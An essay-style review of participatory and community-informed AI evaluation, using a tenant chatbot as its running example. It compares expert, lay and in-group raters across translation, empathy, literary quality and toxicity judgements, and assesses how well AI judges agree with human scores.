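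Affected people also have unequal stakes. For example, a tenant may lose her home while a taxpayer loses a few pennies. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes a version of the principle that gives each person influence in proportion to her stake, which seems to suit the chatbot better than one vote each. For people who can't vote, such as young children, Goodin suggests guardians who are close to them and understand their interests.

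*Defining the demos* proposes instead that any group may run its own affairs but must not harm outsiders. The legal aid organisation could then design its chatbot as it liked, as long as the chatbot didn't harm tenants. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as harm, and tenants would have a good claim to take part in that decision.

Every version of the principle gives people a say over decisions, not over facts. Tenants can't vote to change a court deadline, but they have a much stronger claim to help decide whether getting repairs for many tenants is worth a few evictions.

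### Harms that nobody thought to test

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on "bias" in language technology to find out what harm each one addressed and what it measured. About a third gave no apparent ethical reason for the work, and many of the rest didn't explain who would be harmed or how. Thirty papers mentioned systems that might distribute things like jobs or credit unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce that harm. The paper recommends that researchers start from the experience of the people a system affects, and reconsider how much power those people have over it.

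The survey is good evidence that researchers had overlooked important harms by 2020. It doesn't show that affected communities would have found them, because it didn't compare the papers with what communities say.

Communities can name a harm without getting anyone to test for it. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a 2024 workshop where Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology discussed New York City's law on auditing AI hiring tools, which covers bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Advocates who asked why the law left out disability were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued at the workshop for choosing risks by their effect on vulnerable people and large groups rather than by how easy they are to measure.

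### From rating to deciding

Raters can judge only what they are shown. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), 19 people from five African cultural communities each rated 40 AI-generated stories meant for their community. They could report that a story misrepresented their culture, but by then it was too late to ask for something other than stories.

Participatory design brings people in while they can still change what the system does. The practice began largely in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions helped to shape the computer systems their members would have to use. Tenants who help design a chatbot might ask for things that scoring its answers wouldn't reveal, such as drafting a repair request instead of explaining the law, or deleting their questions so that a landlord's lawyer can never obtain them.

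Inviting people early doesn't necessarily give them any power, though. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article about American city programmes, arranges involvement on eight rungs, from least power to most:

| Rung | What people can do | For the tenant chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and therapy (two rungs) | Nothing. The organisers want their endorsement, or want to change their attitudes | Tenants join an "advisory panel" that exists for the press release |
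| Informing | Hear about decisions | Tenants get a leaflet about the chatbot |
| Consultation | Give opinions that nobody has to follow | Tenants fill in a survey |
| Placation | Advise, or hold a few seats, while others keep the final say | Two tenants sit on a committee of ten |
| Partnership | Share decisions under agreed rules | Tenants and the organisation must both approve the rubric |
| Delegated power | Hold the deciding vote or a veto on some matters | Tenants can block the launch |
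| Citizen control | Run the programme | A tenants' union owns the chatbot and hires the vendor |

Arnstein's ladder of participation classes informing, consultation and placation as tokenism, which seems too harsh for some parts of an evaluation. Consulting tenants about whether an answer is easy to understand may be enough, and many of them would rather have a working chatbot than sit on a committee. But the ladder is useful for checking claims of participation, because applying it means finding out what happens when the participants disagree with the organisers.

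Most evaluations of AI give affected communities little say in their design. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that even projects that involve community members rarely let them help design the measures. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) similarly criticizes Arena and SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, for not involving communities in the Global South in choosing topics or defining a correct answer.

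*MonitrLLM* (2026) instead starts from a community's own tasks and definition of success. It is a browser extension with a report form that each community can adapt. In a two-week trial, 26 college students used it to file 206 reports on how well ChatGPT handled their requests. The trial shows that people will file such reports for at least two weeks, but it does not yet show that anyone will act on them.

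### Turning workshops into rubrics

Wallach and colleagues suggested that people without technical training could help define what an evaluation measures, but they didn't explain how. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They aimed to measure whether AI-generated images show an object in a way that people from its culture find appropriate.

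They worked with 27 people: ten blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine current or former residents of Tamil Nadu, and eight of Kerala. Members of the research team who belonged to each community chose two objects:

- **Blind and low-vision people:** a guide cane, which the user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille.
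- **Tamil Nadu:** the pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the mridangam, a drum.
- **Kerala:** the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs, or listened to descriptions of them. They discussed 10 images of each British object and 16 of each Indian one. For each image, they said whether it could represent the object to the public, and why. They then listed the most important features of a good picture.

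The researchers turned these discussions into six rubrics with 48 yes-or-no criteria in total. An image passed only if it met every criterion for its object. Participants were mainly concerned with whether the object could do its job and whether a viewer might mistake it for something else. For instance, a guide cane with a curved handle fails because it looks like a walking stick, which is used mostly by sighted people. The researchers left out criteria that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a cane could have red reflective tape.

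When the researchers applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched the participants' majority view on over 80% of them. This is a weak test, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because the rubrics drew on those same opinions. The participants had also disagreed on a third of the images.

### How the machine-written rubrics differed

Johnson and colleagues also had the AI model GPT-4o write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the saree was nearly the same as the workshop's, except that it allowed silk as well as cotton. Others contained mistakes. The rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen, which is no use to a blind person. It also required rows of raised dots, but not the cells of two columns and three or four rows that make braille readable. The drum rubric left out the black circular membrane that gives the mridangam its tone. The cane rubric required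 a red band, although red tape often signals that the user is both deaf and blind.

The comparison used only one machine-written rubric per object, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might well avoid some of these errors. Johnson and colleagues argue that communities would still have a role, because they can choose between equally accurate pictures. For example, real notetakers have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one. The blind participants preferred images with braille keyboards, which emphasise touch and fit their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. This is a good argument, but the finished rubric accepts either keyboard, so the participants' preference had no effect on any image's score.

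### Where the AI judge failed

The researchers next generated 300 new images, 50 of each object, with five image models. For each object, the researcher who had led the workshop scored the images by hand. GPT-4o then scored them with the same rubric. The last column below shows how often a judge would have agreed with the researcher by rejecting every image without looking:

| Object | Researcher's pass rate | AI judge's pass rate | Agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
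|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Because most of the images were bad, agreement of 78% to 88% is less impressive than it sounds. Rejecting every image would have matched or beaten the AI judge on every object except the cane. Cohen's kappa is about 0.67 for the cane but only 0.14 for the pallanguzhi and zero for the boat. The AI judge passed about two of the nine pallanguzhi images that the researcher passed.

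The AI judge agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille was valid and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Tossing a coin would give about 50%. Many of the criteria it did badly on involved shape or arrangement, and participants had considered many of them very important. Others involved materials, such as the skin of a drum, which people also find hard to identify in a picture. Later models may read images better, but that would not solve every problem.

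The rubrics caused some of the trouble. A second researcher, who had not attended the workshops, scored the same images and agreed with the first on only 64% of the canes, lower than the AI judge's 84%. On the saree, the two researchers often disagreed about what counted as "heavy embellishment". The workshop leader remembered that participants had accepted a decorated border, while the second researcher thought the rule banned all decoration. Example images would help, as would asking participants to check some of the scores.

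Even so, the hand-scored rubrics gave developers something specific to fix. One image model mostly failed on the mridangam because it added decorative patterns to the drum, while the other four always left out the black membrane.

### A health test in three Indian languages

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a community-built test of how language models answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Its partners were Microsoft Research India; the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public involvement in AI; and Karya, which provides paid digital work to people with few opportunities.

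The researchers first interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, to learn what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen data workers then wrote 810 questions in their native languages. One asked whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women at home recommend breastfeeding immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Unlike most medical exam questions, these involve family and custom as well as medicine.

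Three models answered the questions, and 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had helped write the questions, judged the answers. They rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and chose the better answer in each pair. Overall they preferred Qwen3, a Chinese model, to the Indian model Sarvam-M, and ranked Meta's Llama 3.1 last. GPT-4o, acting as an AI judge, put Sarvam-M first. The scores of the study's two AI judges had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

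That low correlation doesn't show that the people were right, because there were no reference answers and the raters said accuracy was hard to judge. A fluent but wrong answer about dengue fever could therefore have scored well. Hamna and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety need a separate rubric for experts.

The community had much more influence on the questions than on the scoring. The health organisations had stressed that a good reply should begin by asking for missing details and should consider the person's family and social situation. But the test allowed only one question and one answer, so the researchers reduced this advice to the four general criteria, which they could probably have written without interviewing anyone. The researchers also influenced the questions, as when several workers wrote about rat bites after the researchers gave an example about snakebite.

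### Who speaks for a community

Táíwò accepts that social position affects what people know, but objects to how institutions use the idea. A journalist once offered to hand him a story because he is Black and she was not. But he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. The advantages that brought him into the conversation also made him unlike the people she wanted him to represent. He warns of "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda.

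Community evaluations are open to the same objection. Fourteen of the fifteen people who wrote Samiksha's questions had a university education, and all used chatbots regularly. Johnson and colleagues recruited through their own networks and held the workshops in English. They also warn that leaving out contested criteria may reproduce the views of a community's dominant members. A tenants' panel that meets on weekday afternoons will probably miss people who work shifts or are busy moving out.

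Johnson and colleagues reply that their participants are experts on their own experience, not representatives of everyone like them, so their rubrics can't be taken as what the whole community wants. Táíwò proposes building new institutions that answer to the people who are missing, as the residents of Flint did with their scientists. The legal aid organisation could recruit tenants outside the housing court, meet them in the evening, and record their disagreements instead of deleting them. An unrepresentative panel is a poor reason to leave the decision to the vendor's engineers, who are probably even less like the tenants.

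### Pay, time and influence

Communities often do this work for little or no pay. The five health organisations behind Samiksha were unpaid, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay them in future. The organisations were willing to help but didn't have time to write test cases or score answers, so the researchers asked them for a few hour-long conversations and hired workers for the longer tasks, paying 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in Britain and 500 rupees in India. The British payment was worth roughly sixteen times as much, and lower prices in India probably explain only part of the difference.

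Paying people doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to them. Johnson and colleagues describe their one-off workshops as consultation, in Arnstein's sense, and warn that participants may never see better images as a result. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that AI labs and governments, including those of India, Britain and Taiwan, have used its work. This is encouraging, but an institution can use work without letting it change a decision. The legal aid organisation could reduce this doubt by deciding in advance how it will act on the tenants' verdict, for instance by promising not to launch if most of them find the answers unusable.

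### Keeping pace with general-purpose models

A general-purpose model may serve thousands of communities, and companies replace their models every few months. Johnson and colleagues needed about nine people for every two objects. At that rate, a thousand communities would require 9,000 people and produce rubrics for only 2,000 objects. Large AI companies could pay that many participants, but finding a trusted facilitator in each community would be harder. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't scale that far.

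They suggest having an AI model draft each rubric and asking a few community members to check it. A full workshop would then be necessary only when the draft is badly wrong, as it was for the braille notetaker but not for the saree. Evaluators can also reuse a rubric on the next model. But people checking a draft might miss things they would have mentioned if they had started from scratch, and a quick check leaves less time to discuss how a community wants others to see it.

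Communities could also write tests themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* presents Weval, a free platform where a doctor or teacher can describe realistic situations and the qualities of a good answer. Weval then runs the test on popular models. Communities don't need a research team to use it, but it favours people with the time and confidence to write a test.

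Johnson and colleagues also draw on a proposal that communities should concentrate on particular uses of a general-purpose model rather than the whole model. This suits the tenant chatbot well, because the legal aid organisation can ask local tenants what the chatbot should do and how to judge it, even if they have no influence over the company that trained the underlying model. They could reuse their rubric whenever the vendor changes models, but they can only work around faults in the underlying model, not fix them.

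Other methods don't ask people at all. Some have AI models play community members, while Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, infer a community's norms from the posts its members accept online and train a model to write similarly. Human raters and experts preferred the model's replies to those of models trained by other methods. This approach can reach communities that could never organise a workshop, but it gives them no say in how the model uses their posts. Gerard and Volkova caution that acceptance does not mean endorsement or consent, and that it reflects the members most able or willing to take part. They tested the method on communities including eating disorder support groups, where members may leave a post up without wanting a chatbot to imitate it.

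## Where experts and lay people disagree about the same output

Suppose a chatbot explains what to do about a broken boiler, and a panel of tenants rates the answer good while a housing lawyer rates it poor. There are three possible explanations. The tenants may be wrong because they missed an incorrect notice period in the answer. They and the lawyer may apply different standards, with the lawyer checking whether the answer covers the exceptions and the tenants checking whether they could act on it that night. Or their tastes may differ, with the lawyer finding the tone too chatty and the tenants finding it friendly.

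The legal aid organisation needs to know which explanation is right, because each calls for a different response. If the tenants missed an error, the lawyer's verdict should stand. If the lawyer and the tenants applied different standards, it would be better to score coverage and usefulness separately, because an average of the ratings would measure neither. If they differ only in taste, the tenants' preference should decide.

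Ratings alone seldom show whether a disagreement comes from error, different standards or taste, but some signs can help. If one side is wrong, there should be evidence that both sides would accept as proof, such as the text of a statute, and the better-informed side should catch most of the problems the other side catches, and others too. If standards differ, members of each group should agree fairly well with one another and give different reasons from the other group. If tastes differ, people should disagree a good deal even within their own group. None of these signs is conclusive, because careless raters also disagree with one another, and a whole group can share a misconception.

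### Errors that less skilled readers miss

Translation is a good place to look for plain error because anyone who knows both languages can check it against the original. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the methods for judging translations have developed. In the simplest method, a rater gives each translation a single score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), for which the paper cites Freitag and colleagues (2021), experts mark every faulty stretch of text and label its type and severity. Error Span Annotation (ESA), introduced in 2024, is cheaper because raters mark the faults and their severity but not their type. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) explains that MQM calculates the final score from the marks, whereas ESA raters choose a number from 0 to 100, using their marks as a guide.

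The field's main annual competition, at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), relies on professionals. In 2025 it covered 30 language pairs and used human judges for half of them. Professional annotators used MQM for two of those pairs and ESA for the rest, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge nearly all the systems, with several translations of the same text side by side (WMT, 2026). WMT treats these human marks as the "gold standard" in a related contest for software that detects translation errors.

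*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of annotator matters by comparing the errors marked by highly skilled professional translators with those marked by WMT's assessors. The translators found 90% of the errors that the assessors marked, while the assessors found only 21% of the errors that the translators marked. If both percentages refer to roughly the same shared errors, the translators marked about four times as many errors as the assessors. The lopsided overlap suggests that the assessors overlooked many errors, because if the two groups had differed only in taste, each would probably have marked many things that the other accepted.

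This measure favors people who mark a lot. Someone who underlined every word would cover 100% of the errors everyone else marked, and some of the translators' extra marks may be quibbles. The assessors also weren't typical members of the public, since they had to work in two languages. A lay reader who sees only the translation would presumably miss even more errors, because a fluent sentence can mean something quite different from the original.

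Annotators can disagree about a translation without either having overlooked an error. In the same comparison, another group of annotators, who used ESA, found 52% of the errors the translators marked, and the translators found 65% of the errors that group marked, so each group marked many that the other did not. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that separate rounds of human annotation had an agreement score of at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical marks. The annotators agreed less on minor errors than on major ones. Expertise is therefore most useful for finding serious mistakes, and an expert's view of a slightly awkward phrase is closer to an opinion.

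Even professionals' overall scores depend on how researchers ask for them. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, two professional translators scoring the same Japanese translation differed by an average of 20 points out of 100 when they saw one translation at a time, and by 17 points when they saw three together. A human translation ranked fifth out of ten when the raters saw each version alone, but third when they saw three or four together, although some of the differences in score were only about a point.

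### Facts that a lay person can look up

Lay people come closer to experts in fact-checking. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) reports a series of large studies in which crowd workers judged whether public statements were true. Their judgements often matched those of professional fact-checkers, and their work improved over time.

A likely reason is that a lay person can do part of a fact-checker's job. Professionals look for the source of a claim, search for evidence and discuss the case until they agree. Crowd workers can at least search for evidence, and Soprano studied their searches and the sources they used. By contrast, a rater who doesn't know Japanese can't make up for that by searching. The legal aid organisation could apply this to its own tests by giving tenants the official page on notice periods, so that they could probably catch a false deadline they would otherwise miss.

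When crowds and fact-checkers disagree, error is the most natural explanation, because a statement is usually true or false whatever people think of it. Soprano identifies cognitive biases that distort workers' judgements, and warns that people may judge less well when a statement is very recent or touches on a personal or sensitive subject. Differing standards also explain some disagreement, since one person may call a claim "imprecise" that another calls "inaccurate".

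### Recognising empathy

It is harder to say who is right about empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to offer support. Three experts, a larger number of crowd workers and three AI models rated the replies on 21 components of empathic communication taken from four rating schemes. One component, for example, was whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more.

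The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large gaps between ratings more than small ones. The median across the 21 components was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20, but its table of results supports 0.33.) The AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 with the experts, but the researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, so the score doesn't show that it is better than an expert. Its kappa with the experts was only 0.17 on one of the most important components, whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions.

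Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the workers gave supporters credit for meaning well. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. Four crowd workers put it in four different categories, and only one called it dismissive. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in that way.

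Some of this disagreement looks like error. Everyone had the same transcript, and four incompatible readings of one sentence can't all be correct. Crowd workers were still less reliable than experts after an hour of training, and averaging several workers' ratings didn't eliminate the difference. In other cases, experts and crowd workers noticed the same thing but judged it by different standards. When a supporter asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", the experts and a crowd worker all saw an attempt to explore the person's situation. The crowd worker rated it strong, but the experts rated it weak because it left the person to find support elsewhere.

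However, raters using one of the schemes judge whether a reply would make the person feel understood, accepted or cared for. The person who received the reply is the best judge of that, and the researchers had ratings from some of the support-seekers. On six of the scheme's nine components, the crowd's ratings agreed more closely with the support-seekers' (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' did (0.11).

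Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the support-seekers may both have been generous out of politeness. The worry is reasonable because kappa treats a rater who is consistently one point stricter as disagreeing, even if she ranks the replies in the same order. Comparing rankings would have tested the experts more fairly. Still, their low kappa is a good reason not to treat their ratings as a record of how people felt. The experts may be right that a reply ignored everything taught in empathic listening training, but the person who received it may still have felt better.

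### Who prefers AI prose

Experts and lay readers can prefer opposite outputs when they judge literary quality, and there is no original text or statute to settle the dispute. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers worked from sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt's content. The AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

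Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they were also shown a passage by the original author and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers were the trained readers, but they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited on Prolific. Three trained readers and about twenty general readers judged each pair, giving 10,920 judgements in total.

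In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They compared its output with the human excerpts in the same way.

The paper gives its results as odds ratios, where a number above 1 means that readers favoured the AI excerpt. These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. They divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, and in a choice between two texts each is the inverse of the other. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, then

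odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

This formula reproduces the probabilities that the paper gives for the fine-tuned models. The table applies it to the prompted models as well, and adds Fleiss' kappa, an agreement statistic for more than two raters:

| Models and question | Trained readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
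| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

With prompted models, the trained readers clearly preferred the human prose, while the general readers leaned towards the AI's. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' choices as "six- to eight-fold preferences", but these readers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, the general readers by a wider margin. The trained readers also agreed with each other more on quality but slightly less on style.

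Mistakes by general readers may explain part of the disagreement about style, because readers could compare each imitation with the original. When the models were only prompted, general readers split almost evenly and hardly agreed with one another, while trained readers had a clear and fairly consistent preference. After fine-tuning produced closer imitations, general readers chose the AI 80% of the time and agreed with one another more. They could evidently recognise a strong resemblance but had probably missed weaker ones.

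Different standards better explain disagreements about quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons the same trained readers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and often picked out the same details as one another. In one pair, a trained reader praised an excerpt for its idiosyncratic narrative voice, while a lay judge marked it down because it was hard to follow and needed rereading. Neither judgment was a mistake, since both readers had noticed that the prose was unusual.

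Taste seems to account for much of the disagreement among general readers. Their kappa of 0.08 on quality means that one reader's choice barely predicts another's. Carelessness could produce the same figure, though the researchers excluded people who rushed or who used AI to write their explanations. The general readers' choices weren't random, either. If we treat kappa as a single reader's reliability, the formula for averaging several raters gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the nineteen general readers who judged each pair of prompted texts, and 0.68 for the three trained readers. So roughly nineteen general readers give as steady a verdict as three trained ones, but the two verdicts will often differ.

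The trained readers seem to have objected to particular habits in AI prose. They evidently didn't dislike all machine writing, since they did not reject the fine-tuned excerpts. An AI detector recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the prompted excerpts that scored higher on the detector did worse with trained readers. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect, and most of it is unexplained.

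Most of these trained readers were still students on writing programmes, and the human excerpts came from their classmates and peers, so they may have favoured the kind of prose their programmes teach. Their preference for the fine-tuned AI suggests that any such bias was limited. All three models date from 2024, and a current model might avoid many of their habits without fine-tuning. The 450-word excerpts were also too short to test plot or whether a reader would finish the novel.

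Experts may not apply the standards they were trained in. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers afterwards and told them that they had often preferred AI excerpts, one admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier piece over the more original one. Rating ten pairs for $75 is different from reading a novel, and it may push experts towards the qualities that are quickest to judge.

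It also helps to separate the quality of a text from its origin. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers identified the origin of poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Nobody can prove that those ratings of beauty were wrong, even though the readers often misjudged who wrote the poems. The paper also cites evidence that people who use AI for writing every day are good at recognising AI-written non-fiction, so practice can teach this skill without literary training.

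### What each kind of reader attends to

People's stated reasons may be rationalisations, so evidence that doesn't depend on them is useful. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five collections of human and AI stories, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in total. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, and recorded which features the prediction relied on. They then sorted the readers into two clusters by those features, without using information about who was an expert.

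Most lay readers fell into one cluster and most critics and professional writers into the other, while literature students were spread across both. The lay cluster gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Its members seem to have liked elaborate sentences as long as the text stayed easy to read. The expert cluster gave more weight to variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and changes of feeling. The stories experts favoured were less cheerful, and their neighbouring sentences were less closely connected. These differences fit what readers in the other study wrote about their choices, which makes it more likely that the two groups do have different standards.

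The experts and the lay readers mostly judged different stories, which is an important weakness in the evidence. In one collection, business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with synopses by a small AI model, and preferred the AI's 58% of the time. In another, experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by older chatbots, and preferred the chatbots' 2% of the time. The better human writing in the second collection could explain much of that gap. It could also affect the clusters, since a feature can influence readers' choices only if the stories differ in it.

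Marco and colleagues argue that researchers should treat differences between readers as meaningful, not as noise around one true score. This is persuasive for fiction, where a critic and a casual reader may want different things from a story. But it doesn't apply to every kind of output, because some disagreements arise when an assessor makes an error, such as missing a mistranslated dosage.

### Matching the judge to the quality

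Experts catch errors that lay readers miss when a text must be checked against something lay readers can't see or interpret, such as an original in another language, the law or a patient's condition. Experts in these fields can still disagree, as physicians do, but lay approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct. If the relevant facts are easy to look up, lay raters with good sources and enough time may do nearly as well as experts. Experts could then concentrate on the disputed cases and a sample of the rest, in case the lay raters have agreed on a mistake.

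Only the reader can report whether she felt listened to or enjoyed a story. Experts and crowd workers can only predict her reaction, and although crowd workers agreed with support-seekers more than experts did, their agreement was still modest. It is therefore better to ask the people who will use the system. To find out whether they understood an answer, it is better still to test them, because people can believe they have understood when they haven't. The legal aid organisation could ask tenants to read the chatbot's reply and then say what they would do next and by what date.

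Whether experts or lay readers should judge literary quality depends on the purpose. A publisher should ask many general readers to find out what will sell, and a few trained readers to find out whether a manuscript is original. Judging empathy also requires both groups. A counselling service might want experts to check for dismissive replies, which crowd workers often missed, and clients to report whether they felt understood.

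When it isn't clear why the lawyer and the tenants disagree about an answer, the organisation could show each side the other's reasons and ask both to rate the answer again. Tenants who learn that the answer gives the wrong notice period will presumably withdraw their approval, but they have no reason to do so if the lawyer's only complaint is that it sounds too chatty.

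## Whether belonging to a group changes how people judge harm

Lay raters can also disagree with one another, sometimes according to the groups they belong to. Suppose the tenant chatbot advises a woman who pays with a housing voucher to assure landlords that she isn't like most voucher tenants. The legal aid organisation asks raters whether the reply is harmful. One rater in ten has used a voucher, and 70% of voucher users would call the reply harmful, compared with 20% of everyone else.

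A rater picked at random will call the reply harmful with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25. The formula behind Condorcet's theorem gives about a 10% chance that a majority of five random raters will call it harmful, compared with about 84% for five voucher users. Of the random panels, 59% (0.9⁵) contain no voucher users. Recruiting more people at random makes a harmful verdict even less likely, because only a quarter of the population thinks the reply is harmful.

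Neither panel is mistaken, since one shows what most people think of the reply and the other shows what most voucher users think. The moral claim of affected people is a reason to care about the voucher users' view, but the organisation also needs to know how often the panels differ this much, because recruiting voucher users for every question would be slow and expensive.

### Group members and outsiders rating the same posts

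In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared raters who belonged to the group a post was about (in-group) with raters who did not (out-group). They started with 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. An AI model then wrote a comment before and after each post to create further versions, bringing the total to 6,822. The 828 raters lived in the United States and were recruited through Prolific. Three in-group and three out-group raters scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

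Group members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. When they disagreed, it was usually the outsiders who saw harm, particularly in posts about women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asians, however, Asian raters more often saw harm where outsiders saw none. So for several groups, adding group members to a panel would lower the amount of harm it reports rather than raise it.

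The wording of the question may explain some of the outsiders' apparent oversensitivity. Group members could judge by their own reactions, while outsiders had to imagine someone else's. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. On average, people expected the images to harm others more than themselves. If the outsiders had rated the posts by their own reactions, they might have flagged fewer.

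Chance could also account for much of the 27.5%, because each panel has only three people. Suppose every rater, from either side, has the same probability p of calling a particular post toxic. A majority of three will then call it toxic with probability m = 3p² − 2p³, and two such panels will disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). This probability is 19% if p is 0.2 and 50% if p is 0.5, even though both panels come from the same population.

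Applying this to the whole dataset requires knowing how much p varies from post to post. Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement statistic, gives a rough idea. It ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, and about 40% of posts counted as toxic. If p follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, two panels of three from a single population would disagree on about 26% of posts at the lower alpha and 18% at the higher one. The observed 27.5% is slightly above that range. This estimate probably slightly overstates how much disagreement is due to chance, because real differences between the two sides also lower alpha.

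The direction of the disagreements is better evidence that group members and outsiders judge harm differently. If the disagreements were due to chance alone, outsiders would miss harm about as often as they exaggerate it, but for several groups the errors clearly leaned one way. The 27.5% should be compared with how often two panels of group members disagree with each other, and measuring that would have required a second in-group panel for each post.

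Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether it matters who labels the posts used to train a model to detect toxicity. They trained the same small model three times and compared its judgments on 669 other posts with those of group members. The model agreed with group members on 75.2% of posts after training on in-group labels, 74.9% after training on a majority vote of in-group and out-group raters, and 72.3% after training on out-group labels. In-group labels therefore produced agreement on only about two more posts than the majority vote and about 19 more than out-group labels, even though the test treated in-group judgments as correct. However, half of the raters in the majority vote were group members, far more than random recruitment would supply for most of these groups.

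### How little traits explain on average

Other studies have usually found that a rater's background explains very little about their ratings across many items. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They deliberately chose many borderline requests and recorded the raters' age, gender, ethnicity, politics, education, moral values and empathy, among other things.

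The raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model also included combinations of traits, such as political affiliation together with experience of online abuse. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation were not selected as predictors on their own.

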